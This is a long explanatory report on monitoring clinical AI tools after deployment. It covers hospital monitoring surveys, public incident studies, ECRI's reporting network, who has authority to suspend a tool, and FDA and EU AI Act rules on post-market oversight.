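British finance shows a similar pattern. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 72% of firms said their executives were accountable for particular uses of AI, but most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), adds that 84% had someone accountable for their overall AI framework. That person may know little about a particular tool.

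In the hospital survey, 79% of hospitals evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch and 18% answered "don't know", leaving only about 3% that reported doing neither. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT. If that person does not know whether anyone is monitoring the models, a nurse is unlikely to know either.

The share that monitored all or most of their models varied a lot between hospitals:

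| Type of hospital | Monitored all or most models |
|---|---|
| Independent | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Government-owned | 48% |
| Non-profit | 56% |
| For-profit | 81% |

The high figure for for-profit hospitals may reflect a few large chains, since one central programme can determine many hospitals' answers. Independent hospitals did worst, but there are fewer of them and they use less predictive AI. Combining the survey's figures suggests that about three quarters of the hospitals that did not report monitoring most of their models belong to systems. Help aimed only at small independent hospitals would therefore miss most of this group.

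The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that, in an analysis of the previous year's survey, hospitals were more likely to test models on their own data if they built models themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a hospital system. The researchers suggested that others might not test because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief that testing was not required.

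*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also used the 2024 survey, but included hospitals whose models run outside the patient record. In this broader group, 53% of hospitals monitored most or all of their predictive models after launch. A third (33%) did not test most of their models for accuracy, test most of them for bias or monitor most of them after launch. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI.

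These are the latest national figures on monitoring, but they predate much of the growth in hospitals' use of generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Their study covers adoption, not monitoring.

### 480 public failures

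Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied failures that had become public. They started with 1,365 records from the public AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the reports of these incidents for signs that an organisation had taken the post-launch steps set out in the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from NIST.

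Internal monitoring found only 24 of the 480 failures (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest. In 77.1% of cases, the study found no evidence of *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting evidence about a product's performance and harms after it is on sale. Organisations recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5% of cases, typically after the harm occurred and under outside pressure.

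The 77.1% probably overstates how rare monitoring is, because the software relied largely on keywords. Reporters covering a chatbot's dangerous advice have little reason to describe the company's monitoring programme, so the software could easily count a company with a good programme as having none. Mumtaz and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the software's coding with experts' judgments.

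The researchers acknowledge a different problem with the 5% figure. If a hospital finds a fault and fixes it the next day, the case may never reach a public database. Nobody knows what share of internally found failures gets recorded. If it were 1 in 20, and every failure found by outsiders were recorded, the 24 internal cases would represent 480, and organisations would have found about half of all failures themselves.

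The study also labels incidents "non-compliant", but the label does not mean anyone broke the law. The EU AI Act became law only in 2024, and its monitoring duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The NIST framework is voluntary. The GDPR applied throughout the period, but the researchers considered it relevant to only 219 incidents and could not reach a judgment on 92.2% of those.

Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others, and they put most weight on this contrast. Much of the gap follows from their method, because how an incident came to light was one of the things they used to decide whether monitoring existed.

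When an AI failure becomes public, someone outside the organisation has usually noticed it first, as users did with Claude's faults in 2025. Organisations frequently withdraw failing systems, which suggests that many can stop a system when they have to but mostly lack early warning.

### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, has since 1972 run a network for reporting problems with medical devices. In August 2026 it widened the network to cover AI errors explicitly. Anyone who provides care can report a wrong output or unsafe behaviour, including errors caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential.

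ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe a product is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and "encourage them to correct it", according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They may also publish an alert to warn other hospitals. ECRI doesn't describe any power to force a vendor to repair a product or a hospital to stop using it, so a hospital still needs its own way to act on an alert.

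The network's main advantage is that it can connect cases from different hospitals. Suppose an update causes one serious error in every 20,000 patients. A hospital that sees 10,000 patients a month will have one such error every two months, and its staff will probably treat each as a one-off. Forty hospitals of that size will have 20 a month between them. Even if staff report only a tenth of these, ECRI will receive two similar reports a month about one product.

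Such reports can reveal a fault but cannot measure how common it is. A tool with ten reports is not necessarily worse than one with two, because more hospitals may use it or its users may be more willing to report faults.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, and the answers do not measure how often AI makes errors. It is still worrying that 35% were unsure, because a nurse's warning is supposed to reach these people. The warnings may not be reaching them, or may be reported as ordinary mistakes without mentioning that AI was involved.

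### Too few reports or too many

Easy reporting could swamp the people who read the reports. The imaginary risk tool raises 950 false alerts a month. If nurses reported every one and the tool's owner spent 10 minutes on each, the work would take about 158 hours a month, or one full-time job. Nearly all of the reports would concern behaviour that the hospital had accepted when it approved the tool. The owner would soon skim them, as nurses skim the alerts, and could overlook a real fault, as Anthropic at first did in August 2025.

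ECRI blames under-reporting in hospitals on overly complex reporting systems and on staff not feeling safe to speak up, according to TechTarget (2026). ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the year's ten greatest patient safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. These rankings cover all of health care, not just AI.

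ECRI is probably right about serious errors, and the sceptics are probably right about minor ones. A hospital can keep reporting easy if it does not promise to investigate every report. A button beside each output could record the tool's version, the inputs and the result, so the nurse would only need to add a few words. The owner would read reports of harm or near misses at once and count the rest.

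The number of reports is useful even before anyone reads them. If staff usually send 30 minor reports a month, chance alone will rarely push the number above 46, which is three standard deviations above the average (taking the standard deviation as √30, or about 5.5). A jump to 60 would therefore be worth investigating, though it could be harmless, for example if a training session had just reminded staff about the report button.

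### Who has a reason to keep quiet

The people best placed to report a failing tool are often those who chose it. An executive who promised savings would have to explain why they did not appear, and the committee that approved the tool would have to reopen its decision. A doctor who reports a wrong suggestion after acting on it also reports their own mistake.

The vendor has a commercial reason to play down a fault and also holds much of the evidence, such as the product's change history and complaints from other customers. Even a lawsuit may not produce this evidence quickly. The patients suing UnitedHealth needed a judge's order to get documents from the company's AI Review Board, more than two years after the case began.

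Buyers sometimes admit to a bad purchase and give up the tool. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports on technology leaders who dropped AI products, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. But the reasons included patients ignoring the tools and Epic making them redundant, which are easier to admit in public than harm to a patient.

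Liability affects these incentives too. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief that the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, published in late 2026. The brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and health care organisations. The association has an interest in doctors not taking all the blame, but a doctor who expects to take it alone does have a good reason not to report a near miss. Shared responsibility could also give each party an excuse to wait for the others, unless the hospital has written down who must do what.

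A hospital can weaken some of these incentives when it buys the tool. It can choose an owner to receive warnings who is not the executive who sponsored the purchase. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, advises that purchasing decisions cover whether the hospital can audit the system and who is responsible after an adverse event. The hospital can get those terms much more easily before it signs the contract than after a patient is hurt.

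### The authority to stop

Few organisations seem ready to stop an AI system quickly. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals across industries, and 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026). In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could do it within an hour. ISACA reports elsewhere that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Some of the 56% may have colleagues who know the answer, but that would help little if those colleagues could not be reached during an incident.

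Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, wants buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. He gave this advice in a November 2026 talk in which he also announced ECRI's contract with the FDA to help develop ways to evaluate AI devices in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) quotes him asking hospitals, "Who has the authority?", and divides that authority into the powers to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again.

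It makes sense to give different people the power to override, suspend and restart the tool. Any clinician should be able to override it for one patient. Someone on duty, such as the senior nurse, needs the power to suspend it on a ward, because that has to be possible at night. Restarting it is less urgent and needs evidence that the fault is gone, so that decision can wait for the tool's owner and a specialist who can check the data.

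Suspension is not always the best response. Suppose nurses find 60% of events without any tool. When they trust the tool, they pay less attention to patients with low scores and find only 30% of the events that it misses. If they attend to every patient it flags, the hospital will find this many of the month's 500 events:

| Situation | Flagged by the tool | Found by nurses alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
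| Tool works (80% sensitivity) | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| Tool is faulty (50%), nurses don't know | 250 | 75 | 325 |
| Tool is faulty (50%), nurses know | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Tool is off | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The best response here is to leave the tool on, tell every ward that low scores are unreliable, and repair the data feed. A message to the wards also needs less authority than a shutdown, so it can go out sooner. But the third row depends on the warning restoring the nurses' full attention, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt. If the warning had no effect, switching the tool off would be better once its sensitivity fell below about 43%. Switching it off is also better when the tool acts without a human check, or when its false alerts take nurses away from other patients.

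Before launch, a hospital could set a threshold for turning off an AI tool and let the person on duty apply it. Otherwise a tired nurse must weigh the harm of a faulty tool against the trouble she might get into for turning off an expensive system.

To decide whether to restart the repaired tool, the hospital could run it silently for five days. That would include about 83 patients with the event, plenty to distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 50%, though the hospital would have to wait for their outcomes. If a vendor's update caused the fault, the hospital may also want the previous version back. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends keeping the ability to suspend a system or return to an earlier version, but when the vendor hosts the product, only the vendor can restore the old one.

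### When the old process is gone

The figure of 300 events in the table's last row depends on nurses still knowing how to find these patients without the tool. Before the hospital bought the tool, nurses may have scored every patient on a paper form every few hours. If the hospital has since dropped the form and hired nurses who never used it, its nurses might find far fewer than 300, which would strengthen the case for keeping even a bad tool running.

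Staff cuts can make an AI system hard to suspend. Many European breast screening services have two people read every mammogram. If a service replaces the second reader with an AI and cuts its staff to match, suspending the AI will double the number of readings the remaining radiologists must do. The manager with the authority to suspend it may then decide that the service has too few radiologists to work without it, whatever the evidence about the AI's accuracy.

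A fallback costs money every month and looks wasteful until someone needs it. The cheapest way to test one is a drill. The hospital switches the tool off for an eight-hour shift, with extra staff on hand, and records how many patients the nurses find and how long the work takes. If the nurses can't cope during a planned shutdown, the hospital should fix the fallback before it relies on being able to switch the tool off.

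## What US health regulators ask before and after a product is sold

A hospital has less checking to do if a regulator makes the vendor do some of it. In the United States, the main regulator of medical AI is the FDA, which examines devices before they go on sale but has weaker means of monitoring them afterwards.

### What clearance tests

Most AI devices reach the market through the *510(k)* route, named after a section of the law. The maker does not have to prove that its product improves patients' health. It has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The FDA's reviewers work through these questions:

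1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, the maker needs another route.
2. Does it use the same technology? If so, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness? If so, the maker again needs another route.
4. If they don't, do the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one?

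For an AI that reads scans, those data often come from a test on stored images whose correct diagnosis is known. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires much more clinical evidence. More than 96% of AI products use the 510(k) instead, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

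In December 2025 the association counted over 1,240 authorised AI devices. By September 2026 there were more than 1,500, and a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, seems to contradict this. It cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. It describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

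TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study that found evaluations of patient benefit for only three of more than 1,300 devices. An accurate tool may not help patients if staff ignore its alerts or can't act on them in time, and the 510(k) route doesn't require the maker to check whether it does.

### Recalls and reports of harm

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. (The FDA's definition of a recall includes repairs, such as software patches, that leave a product in use.) About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of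 the recalled products had no reported clinical validation.

This is some evidence that weak approval, rather than later change, causes the failures. The timing of the recalls is weaker evidence than it looks, because most AI devices are new. If recalls arrived at a steady rate and every device had been on sale for two years, half of all recalls would fall in the first year even if devices had no tendency to fail early. The link between recalls and missing validation is stronger evidence, but makers who skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways, and the public summary of a clearance may omit a test that the maker did carry out.

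Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. The American Hospital Association complains that the reporting form's only categories are malfunction, injury and death. A risk tool whose predictions have slowly become too high doesn't fit any of these well, and perhaps nobody will connect it with a particular patient's injury.

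Researchers have found the reports hard to use. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the system cannot properly assess whether AI devices are safe. Nearly all of those reports concerned a handful of products, but the scarcity of reports about the others does not show that they caused no harm.

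An earlier study, *More than algorithms* by David Lyell and colleagues (2023), is more informative about causes. In 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, about four in five problems were with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, and only about one in ten were with the algorithm. This resembles Kopanitsa's finding about missing and late inputs. A test on clean stored images would reveal few such problems, which supports both more realistic testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

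The evidence therefore shows that many products go on sale after thin testing and some soon need repair. It can't show that later change matters less, because a gradual loss of accuracy would rarely appear in either set of records. Stricter FDA tests also would not have covered every bad tool, such as the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic released without FDA clearance.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

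A maker normally needs a new 510(k) before making a major change to a device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily qualify. With a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the FDA reviews certain changes before the maker makes them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorized it to.

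The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it made final in December 2024, asks for a plan in three parts:

1. **A description of the changes.** The maker lists each one specifically. "Improve the model" would be too vague.
2. **A protocol.** The maker states which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
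3. **An impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose the imaginary risk tool is a cleared device that its maker plans to retrain every year on recent patient records. Under the protocol, each new version must reach 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on records not used in training, and must do no worse than the cleared version for dialysis patients.

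| What the maker wants to do | What happens under this plan |
|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that passes every test | It documents the results and releases the version without a new submission |
| Release a retrained version that reaches only 76% sensitivity | It may not release the version under the plan |
| Lower the required sensitivity to 75% | It must go back to the FDA, because this changes the plan |
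| Lower the alert threshold | The plan doesn't list this, so the ordinary rules on changes apply |
| Offer the tool for children | It needs a new submission, because the FDA reviewed the tool for adults |

If the protocol let each version be 2 points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could take the tool from 80% to 70% even though every update had passed. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon described this danger in 2021 and called it *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where a series of slightly worse drugs can each pass a comparison with the last. Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared would limit the total loss to 2 points. Congress took a similar precaution with predicates by requiring a competitor to compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan.

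A change control plan deals well with improvements that the maker intends. It doesn't cover changes in a hospital's patients, and it would not have helped in Grampian, where the mammography machines' software changed. Customers still depend on the maker to tell them about each update. The law allows the FDA to require notice when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but a maker can give that notice only if it is measuring the device's performance.

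Makers like the idea and want to use it more. In 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*, the trade group AdvaMed asks the FDA to use its existing authority so that patients get improvements promptly.

### Software that is exempt because a clinician can check it

Many of the tools in hospitals never go through any of this. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress decided that some *clinical decision support* software is not a medical device at all. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions:

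- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitor;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, an AI that reads mammograms is a device. Under the fourth, the FDA can leave the checking to a doctor who is able to spot bad advice. But the condition covers only whether the doctor could review the reasoning, not whether they will have time to or how often they will catch an error. In experiments, doctors have often followed faulty advice that they could have checked.

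The FDA read the exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. It counted an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, partly because staff in an emergency have no time to examine the reasoning behind it. It also said that exempt software should offer clinicians options instead of one specific answer. The FDA relaxed that last point in its revised guidance of January 2026. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense, provided the software meets the other conditions.

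Commentators have disagreed about whether this widened the exemption, and both sides have a case. The exemption is set by statute, which the FDA can't rewrite, so a product that gives a single answer may still legally be a device. But in practice its maker can sell it without clearance, which is what matters to the hospital. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened its rules on wellness products but had not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device. Even if that is right, more products could now escape device regulation.

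The relaxation seems harmless for a tool that reminds a doctor of the one recommended vaccine. It is riskier for a language model, which can give a single confident answer with a persuasive explanation that may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A doctor who reads that explanation may therefore not have reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

Exemption also removes the software maker's FDA obligations after the sale. The maker does not have to report malfunctions to the FDA or follow a change control plan. The tool goes unmonitored unless the vendor chooses to monitor it or the hospital does.

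### What HIPAA covers

Federal privacy law applies whether or not software is a medical device. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already requires hospitals and their contractors to assess risks to electronic patient data. In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter version, which is not binding and could change before any final rule. Hospitals would have to keep a written inventory of the technology that touches patient data, update it at least once a year, and install critical security patches within 15 days. HHS explained that the inventory should include AI tools that handle this data, and that a hospital's risk analysis should consider what data each tool can reach and who receives its output.

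Even as proposed, the rule would protect the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital could keep every record secure while its model misses half the patients it should flag. The inventory might still be the most useful part for AI oversight, because a hospital can't monitor a feature it doesn't know it has.

### The 2025 request on real-world performance

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) quotes the agency's interest in "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift". The request's six parts covered performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, the events that should trigger a closer look, how people interact with AI, and users' experience. *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals,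 reports that the FDA acknowledged that makers mainly test their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests don't predict well how a device will behave in a changing hospital.

The agency received more than 100 comments. It had asked about existing practice and proposed no new duties for makers.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA usually tests a device on a representative sample of inputs and checks the outputs. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large for this method.

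The paper sorts the functions of a device along two axes. One is how independently the software acts. As Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists them, the steps are giving information without pointing to an action, directing somebody to an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces some of the FDA's examples:

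| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| The software acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't move a product to a lower step if the rest of the answer tells the patient what to do. A long conversation can move the product to a higher step, because a chatbot may begin with general facts and end with instructions. The FDA also counts excessive caution as a failure, because a tool that sends everybody to the emergency department does harm.

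The FDA's approach to testing before sale borrows from the way doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of whether it recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty and answers consistently when a question is rephrased, among other things. Its maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, using anything from old patient records to a prospective trial. One option is to run the product silently alongside real work, as Dutta and colleagues did with the sepsis model in Massachusetts. The testing would apply to the finished product, not just the language model inside it, which is sensible because the vendor can change the other layers too.

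### Less proof before sale in return for more monitoring

The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after sale. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring could consist of repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

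Innolitics strongly favors monitoring products after sale. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a model and one group of patients, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It adds that the cost of premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics has an obvious commercial interest, but much of the evidence on drift and updates supports its first point.

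Whether the bargain is good depends on how quickly monitoring would find a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives patients 100,000 answers a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If clinicians review a random 200 answers a month, they will take five months on average to find the first dangerous one. By then the chatbot will have given about 500 dangerous answers. In a test before sale, the chatbot would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Automated scoring makes a test of that size practical, although the questions would have to resemble what patients ask.

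Repeating the benchmarks can reveal a change in the model but would probably miss a change in the patients, because an unchanged model should score about as well as before. The trade therefore looks reasonable for products whose errors are common enough to find quickly and mild enough to correct. It looks less reasonable for rare, severe errors, which would come to light only after they had affected patients.

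The FDA has accepted similar reasoning in principle, in guidance on other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on it. It is now trying a version on a small scale in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some digital health companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual premarket requirements. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

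In the paper, the FDA also asks how makers of devices that run on another company's model would detect and respond to an update to that model, for instance through contract terms or technical controls. It suggests that model developers could submit a confidential file to the agency, covering such things as a model's training data and the developer's promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

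None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing procedures, but those for monitoring after sale may need new powers. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't explained which generative tools count as devices or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

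### The comments, the plans for 2027 and the ECRI contract

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, accepts the two axes as a way of thinking about risk but not as a new classification system. It worries that a small change in how a maker describes its product could greatly change what the FDA requires, and that makers would therefore design around the boundary. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

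The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA's concern is that patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. That is hard to dispute for a tool that recommends a new dose today, though a tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is less dangerous.

On 1 October 2026 the FDA published its guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that they include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of the January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Makers had asked the FDA to adapt that draft to both simple and complex products. In August Covington had warned that formal policy on generative AI might take years, as it did for earlier kinds of AI. The new list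 suggests a faster pace, but the FDA doesn't always meet its targets, and one document on the list was carried over from last year.

On 3 December 2026 ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its president, Marcus Schabacker, had described the project two weeks earlier. ECRI wants US hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management.

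Unlike recalls and incident reports, this could show how often a device is right, as well as how often somebody complained. Its value will depend largely on which hospitals volunteer. Large teaching hospitals have the staff to take part, but their results may be a poor guide to how a device performs at a rural hospital with different patients and older equipment. Schabacker advises buyers to ask whether a device's evidence comes from patients like theirs, since performance can vary with factors such as skin colour.

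### Who should monitor, and who should pay

The comments on the 2025 request show how each group would divide the work. MedTech Dive summarises them.

Device makers oppose new general monitoring duties. AdvaMed argues that existing quality management rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association would limit special monitoring to special cases, and suggests that a locked model, which doesn't change by itself, may not need monitoring after sale.

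That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the evidence, since Kopanitsa's four systems were all locked and all lost accuracy or calibration. AdvaMed's argument has a related gap. As Lenz explains, the quality rules require a maker to verify a released product again when its design changes, but a model can become less accurate without any design change. The makers' claim that one set of requirements wouldn't suit every product is more convincing, since a model that measures an organ on a scan may be far more stable than one that depends on hourly vital signs.

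The American Hospital Association wants standards that would require vendors to measure their products' performance, investigate when it falls below a set level, and tell their customers. It argues that hospitals can't inspect how the products work, and that many rural hospitals have no staff to monitor them. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors, not clinicians, to do the monitoring. But the hospitals' association would exempt clinical decision support and administrative tools from these standards, partly because hospitals use some of them for only a few months. The exemption would cover many of the predictive tools that come with hospitals' electronic records systems, for which the FDA already asks the least.

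Hospitals would also accept a version of the trade in which vendors prove less before a sale and monitor more afterward. The association suggests that a vendor with a detailed monitoring plan might get several uses of one product cleared in fewer applications, which would save fees that vendors often pass on to hospitals.

Patients' groups ask for openness more than for any particular division of costs. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights organisation, wants the FDA to count burdens that ordinary performance measures leave out, such as extra visits, unnecessary tests and distress. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, wants patients to know when AI is used in their care and when a vendor has updated the model.

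The medical informatics association AMIA also supports continuous monitoring and wants institutions to pool their data, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University's medical school, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

Neither vendors nor hospitals can monitor a product alone, because each has information the other lacks. Even if a rule made vendors responsible, hospitals would still have to supply data on outcomes, and someone would have to pay to collect it. If vendors paid, they would probably raise their prices to cover the cost, as hospitals say vendors do with application fees. That could still be cheaper than having every hospital build its own monitor for the same product. It wouldn't help small hospitals that have avoided AI because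 they can't afford to oversee it. The American Hospital Association suggests federal training, technical help and possibly grants for those hospitals.

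## What the rules for other sectors require after launch

Outside health care, regulators have divided the work of monitoring AI in several ways. The EU will require vendors to do most of it. US bank supervisors expect banks to do it, even for models they have bought. In California, driverless car companies run their services under permits that the state can narrow at any time.

| Regime | Who must monitor | What they must report | Which changes need a new check | What the regulator can do |
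|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor, with data from the deploying organisation | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | A "substantial modification" | Order a repair, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines |
| US banks | Bank | No routine reports on models | Bank decides | Examine the bank and act on unsafe practices |
| US insurers | Insurer | Answers to examiners' questions | Mostly the insurer decides | Examine the insurer and enforce existing insurance law |
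| Driverless cars in California | Company that runs the cars | Collisions, system failures, hard braking and mileage | Service on new kinds of road or in new conditions | Limit fleet size, places, speed or weather, or suspend the permit |

The EU duties in the table do not apply yet.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The Act's duties after launch mainly concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are systems for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Others are AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

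Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, under a written plan. Much of the data has to come from the organisations that deploy the system. Article 26 requires them to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the vendor about problems. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the authorities.

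This gives each side the work it has the data to do. But neither article specifies how often to measure, how many cases to use or how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, so a vendor could write a weak plan and follow it in full.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor must report one as soon as it finds a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread incident or one that disrupts critical infrastructure. (AI medical devices report most physical harm under device law instead, with similar deadlines.)

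A reporting deadline that starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident suits sudden accidents but works badly for drift. When a risk tool gradually misses more patients, each death looks like an ordinary late diagnosis until somebody compares the tool's scores with outcomes. A vendor with a poor monitoring plan will therefore have few incidents to report.

A *substantial modification* is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Planned retraining does not count, much as under an FDA change control plan. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the vendor does both the original and the new assessment itself.

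Drift does not count as a modification under the Act, because nobody has changed the system. The Act also would not have required a new assessment of the breast screening AI in Grampian when the mammography machines got new software, so the monitoring plan is the only safeguard in both cases.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk duties for the listed uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028.

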